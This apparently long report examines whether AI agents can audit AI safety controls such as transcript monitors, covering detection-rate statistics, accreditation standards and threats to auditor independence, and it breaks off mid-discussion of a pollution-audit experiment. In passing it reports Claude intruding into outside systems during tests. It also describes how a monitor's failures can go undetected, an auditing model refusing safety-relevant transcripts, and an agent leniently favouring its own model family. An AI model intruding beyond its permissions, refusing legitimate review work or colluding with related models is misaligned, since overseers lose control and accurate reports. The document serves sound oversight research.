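# Can AI agents serve as independent auditors of AI safety controls?

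## What an audit of AI safety controls is

An audit of AI safety controls is an outside examination of the measures an AI developer relies on to keep its systems from causing harm. The auditor checks whether those measures exist and whether they work as well as the developer claims. This is similar to a financial audit, in which an accounting firm examines a company's books and signs an opinion on them, but the records in an AI audit are mostly of what AI agents did. An AI agent is a system that runs on a language model and pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, without a person directing each step. Every run leaves a transcript, which is a log of the agent's actions, their results and often the reasoning text it produced along the way.

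Transcripts pile up much faster than people can read them. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched for cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents but missed a batch of relevant transcripts containing a fourth. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, filtered them for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. At five minutes a transcript, one person would need more than 400 working years to read that many. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

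An outside auditor who wants to check a search like that has to go through the same large amount of material, and so has the same reason to use a machine to read it. An auditing agent is an AI agent that carries out some or all of the tasks of an audit. The auditee is both the developer and the system whose safety controls the auditor examines.

### Safety controls and a running example

A safety control is a measure that aims to prevent, detect or limit harmful behaviour by an AI system. One common control is a monitor, which reads agents' transcripts and flags the suspicious ones. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text. A second control is human review, in which a person reads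 what the monitor flagged and decides whether anything went wrong. A third is a permission limit, which removes the agent's ability to take a harmful action, for instance by withholding a password or cutting off the internet. The Anthropic incidents began with a failed permission limit. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

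An auditor can test a permission limit by trying the forbidden action, and can partly test human review by checking who opened which flagged transcript and when. A monitor is harder to test because the claim about it is usually about a rate.

Suppose a developer's monitor reads 100,000 transcripts a month. In 100 of them, an agent commits a serious violation, such as copying credentials it wasn't allowed to access. The developer claims the monitor catches at least 90% of these violations.

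The detection rate is the share of real violations that the monitor flags, so the claim is that it flags at least 90 of the 100. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags. When violations are rare, even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. At a rate of 1%, the monitor flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless transcripts along with 90 real violations, so about one in twelve flagged transcripts contains a real violation.

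The auditor does not know that there are 100 violations, but can read a random sample of the transcripts the monitor did not flag. If the monitor only just meets the developer's claim, 10 violations remain among roughly 99,000 unflagged transcripts, and a sample of 1,000 will contain none of them about 90% of the time. If the monitor catches only half of the violations, a sample of the same size will still contain none about 60% of the time. A clean sample of that size is therefore weak evidence that the monitor meets the claim.

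The auditor needs a set of known violations to test the monitor against. A monitor with a detection rate of exactly 90% would catch 29 violations in a row slightly less than 5% of the time, so 29 out of 29 is about the smallest perfect score that supports a claim of at least 90% detection at the usual 95% confidence. A monitor that only just meets the claim would nearly always miss at least one of the 29, so in practice the auditor wants many more. Violations turn up once in a thousand transcripts, so finding even 29 by random sampling means reading about 29,000 transcripts. At five minutes each, that takes some 2,400 hours, so checking this one claim about one control would take one person well over a year.

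Many copies of an agent running in parallel could review 29,000 transcripts quickly, but they might not recognise the violations. When reviewing transcripts, an auditing agent acts as an LLM judge, a language model that grades or classifies the output of another system. The monitor in the example is also an LLM judge, and the two may belong to the same model family, which means they come from one developer and share training data, methods or ancestry. Suppose the monitor catches only 50 of the 100 violations and the auditing agent, because it is built similarly, recognises only the same 50. The agent would then find no misses and calculate a detection rate of 100%.

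The example is simpler than real cases partly because the developer has made a claim with a number in it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. A claim about a monitor's detection rate is among the easier ones to put into that form, while claims about whether a model would ever try to undermine human control are much harder.

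### Who examines whom

Assessments differ in who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the developer examines its own controls, as Anthropic did when it searched its transcripts. In a second-party assessment, a customer or someone else with a user's interest examines them. For example, a bank might test the monitor before giving the developer's agents access to its accounts. In a third-party assessment, the examining body neither supplies the system nor has a user's interest in it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party" more loosely, for any assessment by outside parties. It says such assessments could have fewer conflicts of interest than internal review and draw on a wider range of expertise and approaches. It also warns that it remains notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors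 want them to.

A third party may go further and formally state that a control, or a company's overall management of its controls, meets a published standard. This is certification, and the organisation that issues the certificate is a certification body. An accreditation body examines the certification body against international standards written for that purpose and recognises it as competent and impartial, so a reader who has never heard of the certifier can still give its certificate some weight.

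Most of this chain is still missing for frontier AI. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported in September 2026 that no standard yet existed for a rigorous AI audit. The most developed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which recommends an accreditation programme for auditors and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. It defines a frontier AI audit as verification and evaluation led by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as the claim that the monitor reads all 100,000 transcripts. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or an organisation, such as the monitor's detection rate.

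Such audits can still vary widely in how much they establish, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. The higher the level, the less the auditor has to take on trust. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's own statements and covers the whole company instead of one system. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

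For the monitor, an audit near the bottom of this scale might recompute the 90% from a spreadsheet the developer supplied. A more demanding audit would draw transcripts directly from the logs. An audit at the top would also have to establish that nobody had removed embarrassing transcripts beforehand. AI agents make recomputing and sampling easier, but they help less with the last task because the difficulty there is getting trustworthy records.

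Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to expire when one of them fails. Developers keep changing their models and software, so a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. If a developer replaces the model behind its monitor, for example, last month's detection rate applies only to the old monitor. They recommend continuous automated monitoring of the parts that change fast, and automated audit procedures wherever feasible.

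### The demand for audits in December 2026

Audits were recently only a proposal, but AI companies have now promised them. On 29 September 2026 the White House launched an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. The accord set no dates, but these followed in early December, after the administration's AI task force met the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed to set up its own team to monitor the safety of its models, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls by the end of December 2026. Each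 also agreed to adopt minimum in-house standards for those controls by the end of January 2027, and aims by then to have had an independent board committee meet and check whether the company is complying.

The order of these dates is slightly awkward because each company is to hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that an auditor would naturally check its controls against. Those standards are also the company's own. The pledges are voluntary, and as Stan notes, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

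Some state laws go further. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, a group that advises lawmakers on such bills, describes measures that passed in 2026. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent third-party audits of frontier developers and sets rules for accessing, retaining and publishing the results. California's SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards for auditors, and its AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits. An auditing agent in California would presumably work under the registration of whoever runs it. Virginia's HB 797 only orders a study of how the state might license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

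### What human reviewers do now

The closest thing to a regular outside audit of a frontier developer is a series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument about misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that several kinds of catastrophic harm are likely to be mitigated. An appendix describes the controls that support the claims about mitigation, including automated monitoring of transcripts after the fact, review of proposed code changes, isolated test environments and classifiers that block actions.

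In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

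This result is useful but limited. Jurkovic and colleagues judged a written case for the controls, working solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. In the running example, an equivalent reviewer would read the developer's account of how it arrived at 90%, find the reasoning inadequate, and conclude that the agents are probably too weak to do much damage anyway. The reviewer still wouldn't know the detection rate. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

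Close reading of this kind can still find flaws in the evidence. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) examined a staff survey that the company had cited as evidence that its models could not automate research. The reviewers objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and noticed that the summary had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. They agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. They would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

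Giving reviewers more access can mean that more of their evidence is hidden from outsiders. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access like that of an employee. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the reviewers saw a private version of the report and extensive other data. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to rely more on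 the reviewers' judgement than before, which makes the reviewers' independence and competence more important.

### Three roles for an AI

"Can an AI agent do the audit?" is too coarse a question, because an AI can enter an audit in quite different capacities.

An AI agent can be a tool for a human auditor, who might ask it to find every transcript in which another agent accessed a password file, then read the results and decide what they mean. The tool may miss some transcripts, and the auditor needs a way to estimate how many, but a person still sees the evidence behind each finding. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI could summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive for the developer to hand over directly.

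An AI agent can do the fieldwork, the stage in which auditors gather evidence and run tests, which they call the determination. The agent chooses which transcripts to sample, decides which contain violations, tests the monitor and drafts the findings. A human auditor then reviews the draft and signs it, but sees mostly what the agent chose to report. If the agent misread a class of violations, the draft may show no sign of the error.

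Fieldwork also includes talking to people. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, because neither can get anything done. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people. An agent partly answers the complaint about documents, because it can read far more of them than a person can. It is less clear that an engineer would tell an agent what she would tell a colleague over lunch, or that the agent would know to ask.

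Finally, an AI could issue the certificate. It would then take over the review and decision stages, checking the evidence and granting or refusing conformity. In an ordinary audit, a named signatory issues the opinion and may withhold it, but here no named person would approve the AI's conclusion before it reached the public. The Transparency Coalition notes that accounting firms risk their reputation when they sign, and that Arthur Andersen collapsed after signing off on Enron's books. An agent has no firm or licence of its own to lose, although the company running it may have both.

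The answer may well differ between these roles. An agent good enough to search transcripts for a human auditor may not be good enough to decide which transcripts matter. Even an agent that does excellent fieldwork may still be the wrong choice to sign the certificate, since someone has to answer for it if the monitor turns out to catch only 50 violations in 100.

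## Which audit tasks the accreditation rules let an AI agent do

Accreditation rules let an AI agent do much of an auditor's fieldwork but reserve the verdict for people. The rules apply only to organisations that hold or want accreditation. The six companies in the White House accord promised to engage an outside auditor, not an accredited one, so their auditors could in principle ignore these rules. But certifiers in other industries have used the rules to divide their work for years, and anyone who builds the accreditation programme that Brundage and colleagues propose would probably start with them.

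### The stages of an assessment

Most of the rules come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes many of them jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission as ISO/IEC standards. ISO/IEC 17000 defines the terms and divides conformity assessment, which means checking whether something meets stated requirements, into stages.

Suppose an auditor is checking a developer's claim that its monitor will catch at least 90% of serious violations. In selection, the auditor chooses what to examine and how, for instance which months of transcripts to sample and where to get a set of known violations. Determination is the fieldwork, in which the auditor runs the monitor on those violations and counts the misses. In the review, someone checks whether the evidence is good enough to support a conclusion. The decision is the conclusion that the monitor does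 or doesn't meet the requirement. Attestation means issuing a statement, such as a certificate, that reports the decision. Surveillance repeats some of this work later to see whether the statement still holds.

### The UKAS and DAkkS bulletin

The clearest guidance on where AI fits into these stages is *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment*, a March 2026 joint bulletin from UKAS and DAkkS, the national accreditation bodies of the United Kingdom and Germany. The bulletin interprets existing standards, which remain the authority, and adds no requirements. Those standards often apply to any technology without naming it.

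A certification body, laboratory or inspection body that starts to use AI must notify its accreditation body as soon as possible. The notice should describe what the system does, what data or knowledge went into its training and how it works technically. It should also state where in the assessment the system is used and how heavily the assessment relies on it. The accreditation body can then decide whether to carry out extra checks. An auditor whose agent runs on a commercial frontier model may struggle to describe the training data, because developers disclose little about it.

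UKAS and DAkkS distinguish three degrees of reliance:

- **Purely administrative support** has no effect on any decision about conformity, and few requirements apply to it.
- **Advisory or decision-support use** feeds into a judgement about conformity. The body must validate the system and employ people competent enough to notice its errors. It must also guard against automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.
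- **Any attempt to delegate decisions to AI** is the highest degree, and the bulletin prohibits it for final decisions on conformity.

The same tool can count as administrative in one use and advisory in another. Translating internal emails is administrative, but translating technical documents that auditors will use as evidence is not. By the same logic, an agent that books interviews with the developer's engineers is doing administrative work, while an agent that summarises the transcripts for the auditor is taking part in the assessment, even if it never offers an opinion.

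The joint bulletin leaves the details of validation largely to each body. UKAS's earlier bulletin of the same title, *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2025), is more specific. UKAS expects a body to validate an AI system by a documented procedure before using it, and to revalidate it if a change affects the original validation. If the system gives questionable results, the body should stop using it until the system has been corrected and rechecked, and should check whether the fault affected earlier assessments. The body should also publish how it uses AI and how it confirmed that the system was suitable.

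Neither bulletin sets a minimum accuracy. To validate an agent that looks for violations in transcripts, an auditor would test it on transcripts whose correct labels are known, and test it again when the supplier changes the model. Suppliers now do that every few months, so the auditor would have to revalidate often or stay on an old version.

UKAS and DAkkS state that current accreditation frameworks do not allow a body to delegate the review and decision function to an AI. Where a standard assigns a certification decision to a competent person, an autonomous system cannot replace that person, "regardless of the system's technical specifications". The table below combines this rule with the certification standards discussed in the next part.

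| Stage | May an AI support it? | May an AI perform it? | May an AI decide the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Yes | In part, for example by drawing a sample | No, people set the scope and the plan |
| Determination | Yes | In part, by running searches and tests after validation | No, an auditor answers for the findings |
| Review | Yes, as an adviser | No | No |
| Decision | Yes, as an adviser | No | No |
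| Attestation | Yes, by drafting the certificate | Not for AI management systems, where an authorised person must sign | No |
| Surveillance | Yes | In part, by repeating searches and tests | No, a person concludes whether the certificate stands |

The bulletin's outright ban covers only review and decision. The other refusals in the table follow from standards that give those tasks to people.

Fieldwork and verdict are less clearly separated than they appear in the table. An agent that sorts 29,000 transcripts into violations and harmless cases makes 29,000 small decisions, and the bulletin doesn't reserve any of them for a person. If the agent then reports that the monitor caught 29 violations out of 29, the person who makes the final decision has little left to decide. UKAS and DAkkS address this in general terms. They require stronger safeguards where a body relies more on an AI for critical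 steps, and suggest checking the AI's results against established procedures. Each body still has to work out how its signatory could check so many results.

The problem is worse during surveillance, after the first certificate has been issued. The rules for management systems then allow a certification body to keep the certificate in force on the audit team leader's positive conclusion, without another independent review, unless something serious turns up. If the team leader relied on an agent that missed a serious issue, the rules don't require anyone else to check the conclusion.

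### Impartiality and competence in the certification standards

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the rules for bodies that certify management systems, which are the policies and processes an organisation uses to set and pursue objectives. The management-system standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which supplements 17021-1 for bodies that certify companies against 42001. NABCB, India's accreditation board for certification bodies, reproduces clauses from 17021-1 and 42006 in its checklist for applicants, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*.

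The impartiality rules are meant to stop certifiers from auditing their own advice. Under 17021-1, a certifier may not offer management-system consultancy, and may not carry out internal audits for the clients it certifies. Staff who have advised a client normally take no part in its audits for at least two years. For 42001 clients, 42006 extends the consultancy ban to AI, information security, data protection and risk management. A certifier may not avoid the ban on internal audits by calling one an inspection. It may point out opportunities for improvement but may not recommend specific solutions. An auditor who records a failure must not suggest what caused it or how to fix it.

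An AI agent could lead a certifier to break that last rule. A general-purpose coding agent that finds that a monitor misses credential theft will tend to propose a fix, because its users usually want one. If the certifier passes the proposal on, it is consulting, and next year it will be auditing its own advice. The certifier would have to instruct the agent to leave out advice and then check that it did. The standard also lists ownership, finances, contracts and shared resources as possible threats to impartiality. Using a developer's own model to audit that developer's controls could create several of these threats at once.

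The competence rules in 42006 describe a human career. Each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- four or more years of full-time work in IT or data protection, plus a year or more of work involving AI systems
- at least 24 hours of training that covers auditing AI management systems
- at least ten audit days, or three management-system audits, within the past five years

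A team leader needs experience of at least three full audits. Reviewers of audit reports must meet the same criteria as the auditors, but the person who makes the final decision can have more general knowledge if someone else did the review.

An agent could complete three practice audits in an afternoon, but it has no work history of the kind the standard requires. More importantly, these criteria don't measure whether an auditor can recognise a violation in a transcript, so a person who had never read an agent's transcript could pass while an agent with an excellent detection rate would fail. The standard partly covers this gap by requiring a competent evaluator to watch a new auditor conduct an audit, and a certifier could adapt that requirement into a measured test for agents.

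The standards also limit how much time an agent can save. ISO/IEC 42006 sets the audit time that a certification requires, and lets a team divide that time among its members but not reduce the total. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, time spent by people who aren't auditors, such as technical experts and translators, doesn't count towards it. An agent's hours presumably wouldn't count either. A certifier could therefore use agents to examine more evidence in the same number of days, but couldn't use them to offer a shorter audit.

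The rules are less clear about outsourcing, which 42006 forbids for 42001 certification. A certifier that pays another company to run an auditing agent may be outsourcing part of the audit, or may only be renting a tool. The joint bulletin notes that sharing data with an outside provider can trigger rules on confidentiality and external provision, but it does not define when a supplier becomes a subcontractor.

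### What the newer standards add

*Governing Artificial Intelligence in Conformity Assessment* (Anastasopoulos, February 2026) argues that ISO's conformity assessment standards already govern AI because they regulate responsibility, competence and impartiality whatever tools an assessor uses. The argument is based partly on three drafts, two of which ISO has since published.

The first, ISO/IEC 17024, covers the certification of people. ISO (2026) published the new edition in March and kept the draft's dedicated clause on AI. The draft, which ISO (2025) had circulated a year earlier, would require a certifier that uses AI to monitor it, validate its outcomes with subject-matter experts, provide human oversight and show that its use is valid, reliable and fair. Certifiers would also have to disclose their use of AI and manage risks to impartiality, such as bias. IAS (2026), an accreditation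 body, describes a 36-month transition to the new edition.

The same draft allows an autonomous system to invigilate a remote examination if it meets the standard's other requirements. The AI would perform the whole task, which resembles a safety monitor's work because both involve watching for misconduct. The certification body must still decide whether to certify the candidate and may not delegate that decision.

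The new edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, was published on 27 March 2026, and inspection bodies have three years to move to it, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*. The draft that Anastasopoulos described treats AI as equipment or an IT system, and requires an inspection body to establish that the AI suits the task and to define when it will accept AI-generated data as evidence.

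The third draft, ISO/IEC 17067, gives guidance on designing certification schemes. It reached the final-draft stage on 18 May 2026 and was still awaiting approval in June. It goes furthest in addressing AI that works alone. Anastasopoulos reports that it covers assessment activities performed exclusively by automated tools, and treats those who design, deploy or operate such a tool as indirectly performing the activity. Under this draft, if a developer's model audited the developer's own monitor, the developer would be indirectly taking part in an assessment of itself, even if an outside firm ran the audit.

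ISO's revised general advice to auditors, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), defines an auditor as a person who conducts an audit. *Remote Audits, AI, and Risk Take Center Stage in ISO 19011:2026* (2026), a summary of the guidelines by the certification company FSNS, reports that AI tools may analyse information and support an audit, but that the auditor remains responsible for evaluating the evidence. Auditors who use such tools should understand their limitations and possible biases, and how these could affect the conclusions.

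### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not vouch for a monitor

A company could hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if its monitor missed half of all violations, because the certificate covers the management system. To grant it, auditors check whether the company has assessed its risks, chosen controls to address them and followed its own procedures.

Suppose the developer's procedure is to test every quarter whether the monitor catches at least 90% of violations. The auditor finds the test records, sees that the monitor passed each time and interviews the employee in charge. But if the developer's test cases were all easy, the monitor could pass every quarter and still catch only 50% of real violations. The certificate would still be correct, because it covers the management system, which would have worked as designed.

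ISO/IEC 42006 directs auditors to determine whether the management system is effective and has met its objectives. A developer that measured 50% and did nothing about it should therefore fail. But the auditor may be relying on the developer's measurement. Surveillance audits also happen only about once a year, and the developer may replace the model behind its monitor several times between them.

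The standards include a warning against reading too much into these certificates. According to NABCB's reproduction of the rule, a 42001 certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

Other kinds of assessment would fit a control better:

- **Testing**, under ISO/IEC 17025, suits the monitor's detection rate. A laboratory would run the monitor on known violations and report the result with its uncertainty.
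- **Verification**, under ISO/IEC 17029, suits the developer's claim. A verifier would establish whether the evidence supports "at least 90%".
- **Inspection**, under ISO/IEC 17020, suits a permission limit. An inspector could check whether a test environment has any route to the internet, the fault behind the Anthropic incidents. ISO (2026) notes that the requirements for an inspection can come from a contract or an internal specification, so nobody would have to write a new standard first.
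- **Product certification**, under ISO/IEC 17065, could combine tests with a formal decision and later surveillance. It needs an agreed requirement to certify against, such as a minimum detection rate on a specified set of violations.

Testing is the natural place to begin with a monitor because it produces a score even when nobody has agreed on a passing score. It's also the work that agents can most readily do. ISO's draft of 17067 (ISO, 2025) has annexes for schemes that include each of these kinds of assessment, so a scheme owner could combine several.

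No accredited scheme of any of these kinds appears to exist for frontier safety controls, which fits Krywko's report in September that there was still no standard for a rigorous AI audit. *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes*, a draft on the website of the Indian standards bureau (BIS), offers guidance on building schemes for AI systems. Someone would still have to write the scheme and decide what a monitor must catch. ISO says that 42006 can form part of a product scheme under 17065, so a future scheme could both test the monitor and audit the management around it.

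### What financial audit regulators expect

Financial regulators have also left responsibility with people. In July 2024, staff of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the model for Brundage and colleagues' "auditor of auditors", reported on generative AI. The audit firms they consulted were using it mainly for administrative work and research. Firms said that an employee who used such a tool remained responsible for the result.

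The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published more practical guidance in June 2025 on how auditors might use and document AI tools. It also reviewed the six largest audit firms and found that they weren't formally monitoring how their automated tools affected audit quality. Even these firms, which have far more money and experience than any auditor of AI safety controls, did not know whether the tools improved their audits.

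In the UK, a named individual signs the audit report on the firm's behalf, while in the US the firm signs and discloses the lead partner's name in a separate filing. In both countries, a reader can find out who led the audit, and a regulator can pursue both that person and the firm.

### Whether the decision has to be human

UKAS and DAkkS require a human to make the decision because some of the standards assign it to a competent person, and an AI system is not a person. On its own, this is a weak reason to keep the rule. 17021-1 dates from 2015, when its drafters had little reason to ask whether software might decide, and a committee could change the wording. But the 17024 committee considered AI and still kept the decision with the certification body. It also required human oversight, even though it let a machine watch the examination.

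Legal responsibility is a better reason, but it supports a weaker rule, which is that someone must answer for the certificate. Under 17021-1, a certification body must be a legal entity that others can hold responsible, keep authority over its decisions, and have insurance or reserves to cover its liabilities. 42006 adds that the cover must be in proportion to the client's turnover, which for a frontier developer would mean a very large policy. All these duties fall on the organisation, so it could meet them while its software weighed the evidence and made the decisions, much as a bank remains liable for the loans its software approves.

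Requiring a named person to sign the certificate adds a safeguard that company liability alone does not provide. She can refuse to sign, and she may lose her career if she signs something she should have questioned. This gives her a reason to demand better evidence before the certificate is issued, whereas insurance pays only after the damage. But the incentive works only if she can examine the evidence. If an agent gives her a clean summary of 29,000 transcripts and she has an hour to approve it, she takes the blame for errors she could not realistically have found.

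The remaining reason for leaving the decision to people, reliability, could weaken as agents improve. If an agent wrongly approved fewer controls than experienced human deciders did on cases with known answers, leaving the decision to people would let more bad controls through, though it would keep responsibility clearer. One compromise would be to require both the agent and a person to approve each certificate. That would reduce wrongful approvals but increase wrongful refusals. It would also require a rule change, because refusing certification is a certification decision, which the current rules don't let an AI make alone.

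Nobody has the evidence to justify such a change yet. Certifiers rarely learn whether their decisions were right, because a monitor can miss half of all violations for years without anyone noticing, so nobody knows the human error rate that an agent would have to beat. Average accuracy is also an incomplete measure, because a person who misjudges a monitor usually affects one certificate, but if many certifiers used the same model, one flaw in it could cause the same error in all of their certificates.

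The duty to answer for a certificate should therefore remain however good agents become, but whether a person must make each decision should depend on test results. Requiring this is sensible for now, but it protects the public much less than it appears to if an agent has done the fieldwork and nobody has checked the agent.

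## Checking who controls and pays for the auditing agent

An auditor who relies on an agent also relies on the company that trained it, the company that hosts it and whoever pays for its use. A frontier developer under audit could be all three. Accountants' long-established way of classifying such conflicts of interest also works for agents, although the conflicts arise in different places.

### Five threats to independence

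The international code of ethics for accountants lists five threats to an auditor's objectivity: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation.

Self-interest is the risk that a financial or other stake will sway the auditor's judgement. The company that trained an auditing agent may profit from a clean report, and the audit firm that runs it may want to keep the client, even though the agent itself owns no shares and earns no fee.

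Self-review happens when auditors check their own work or their firm's. Suppose a developer used its model to write the monitor's instructions, and the auditor uses the same model to judge whether those instructions cover credential theft. If the model missed one way of stealing credentials when writing the instructions, it may well miss it again when reviewing them. Starting a new session wouldn't help, because the model would still be the same.

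An advocacy threat exists when an auditor has promoted the client's position, for example by helping to sell its shares. An agent would face a similar threat if the developer had used it to draft the argument that the monitor works and its memory still held notes from that job. The auditor can fix this by wiping the agent's memory, which isn't possible with a person.

Familiarity is the sympathy that grows out of a long or close relationship. An agent may favour output from its own model family, even though it doesn't form friendships with engineers. Wiping the agent's memory does not remove this preference, which comes from its training.

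Intimidation is pressure on the auditor, such as a threat to hire someone else. A developer gains nothing by threatening an agent, but it can threaten the audit firm. If the firm's methods depend on the developer's model, the developer can threaten to cut off access to that model.

### How an auditee could control an agent

A developer that wants a human auditor to be lenient has to persuade, pay or threaten them. If the developer supplies the auditing agent, it could influence the agent by changing a setting, and the auditor might never notice.

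| What the auditee controls | How it could distort the audit | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Training could make the agent lenient towards the developer's controls | Use another supplier's model, or repeat a sample of the work with one |
| The version and instructions | A silent change could alter what the agent counts as a violation | Fix the version by contract, write the instructions independently, and rerun a secret set of known cases during the audit |
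| The hosting | The developer could alter the agent's inputs or results, or switch it off | Run the agent on machines that the auditor or a third party controls |
| The query log | The developer could learn what the auditor is looking for | Ban the developer from viewing, keeping or training on queries |
| The usage limits | A small quota could shrink the sample | Agree on capacity beforehand and report what the agent left unread |
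| The safeguards | The agent could refuse to read the most serious transcripts | Agree in writing which safeguards are on, and count refusals |

Evaluators who test developers' models through an online service already run into several of these problems. Brundage and colleagues report that providers have switched to weaker models without notice when overloaded, updated models during an evaluation, and set "crushingly low" usage limits. These practices can spoil an audit even when the provider doesn't intend to interfere.

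A usage limit can change what the auditor can conclude. In the running example, the auditor needs about 29,000 transcripts to find 29 violations. If the developer's quota lets the agent read only 14,000 before the deadline, the auditor can expect to find about 14. Even if the monitor caught all 14, the auditor could claim only about 80% detection at 95% confidence, which is too low to confirm the developer's claim of 90%.

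Keeping the model version fixed is easy if the auditor has a copy, because a checksum will reveal any change to the file. With a hosted model, the auditor has to infer changes from the agent's behaviour. Brundage and colleagues mention an early tool, stampr-AI, that looks for changes in a model's "fingerprint". Rerunning known cases can also reveal changes, but it could miss a model that had become lenient only towards its own developer's monitor, unless the known cases closely resembled that developer's transcripts.

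The ban on viewing queries is hard to enforce while the agent runs on the developer's servers. Brundage and colleagues suggest putting distinctive marker text into test material so that auditors can later detect whether a model has trained on it, but the marker wouldn't reveal whether an engineer had read the queries. They also report that companies often decline to promise not to train on evaluation data.

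Separate hosting handles this better, but the developer may not want confidential transcripts to leave its premises. One solution is to install machines there that only the auditor can operate. If the auditor must use the developer's servers, it at least needs the right to inspect them. The Future of Life Institute (2026) describes draft EU rules that would give official evaluators access to a provider's hosting infrastructure and every level of access its employees have. Those rules concern the model under evaluation, but an auditor could ask for similar terms for its own agent.

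Switching to a rival's model creates a new conflict of interest, because the rival might benefit from a damning report. The rival would also receive the auditee's transcripts if it hosted the agent. A model that anyone can download and run avoids both problems, though it may be less capable.

A model with strict cybersecurity safeguards might refuse to analyse a transcript of a break-in because the task resembles a request for help with hacking. The supplier decides who may use the model without those safeguards. An auditor who can't get that permission should count every refused transcript as unread, since counting it as harmless would make the monitor look better than it is.

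### Captured human auditors and the Gujarat experiment

Human auditors are not very independent themselves. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember behind the state's new auditor laws, said evaluators had told her they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) compares auditing in nine high-risk settings. It cites research literature suggesting that auditors chosen by the auditee have a reason to be lenient if they want the job again, while auditors appointed by a public body have a reason to do good work. Its case studies did not measure how well each arrangement performs.

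*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain industrial plants to submit yearly pollution audits. The plants chose and paid the private firms that audited them. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years and left the rest under the old ones.

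Under the new rules, each plant was randomly assigned an auditor instead of choosing its own. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff also carried out back-checks, returning to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditor's measurements. In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

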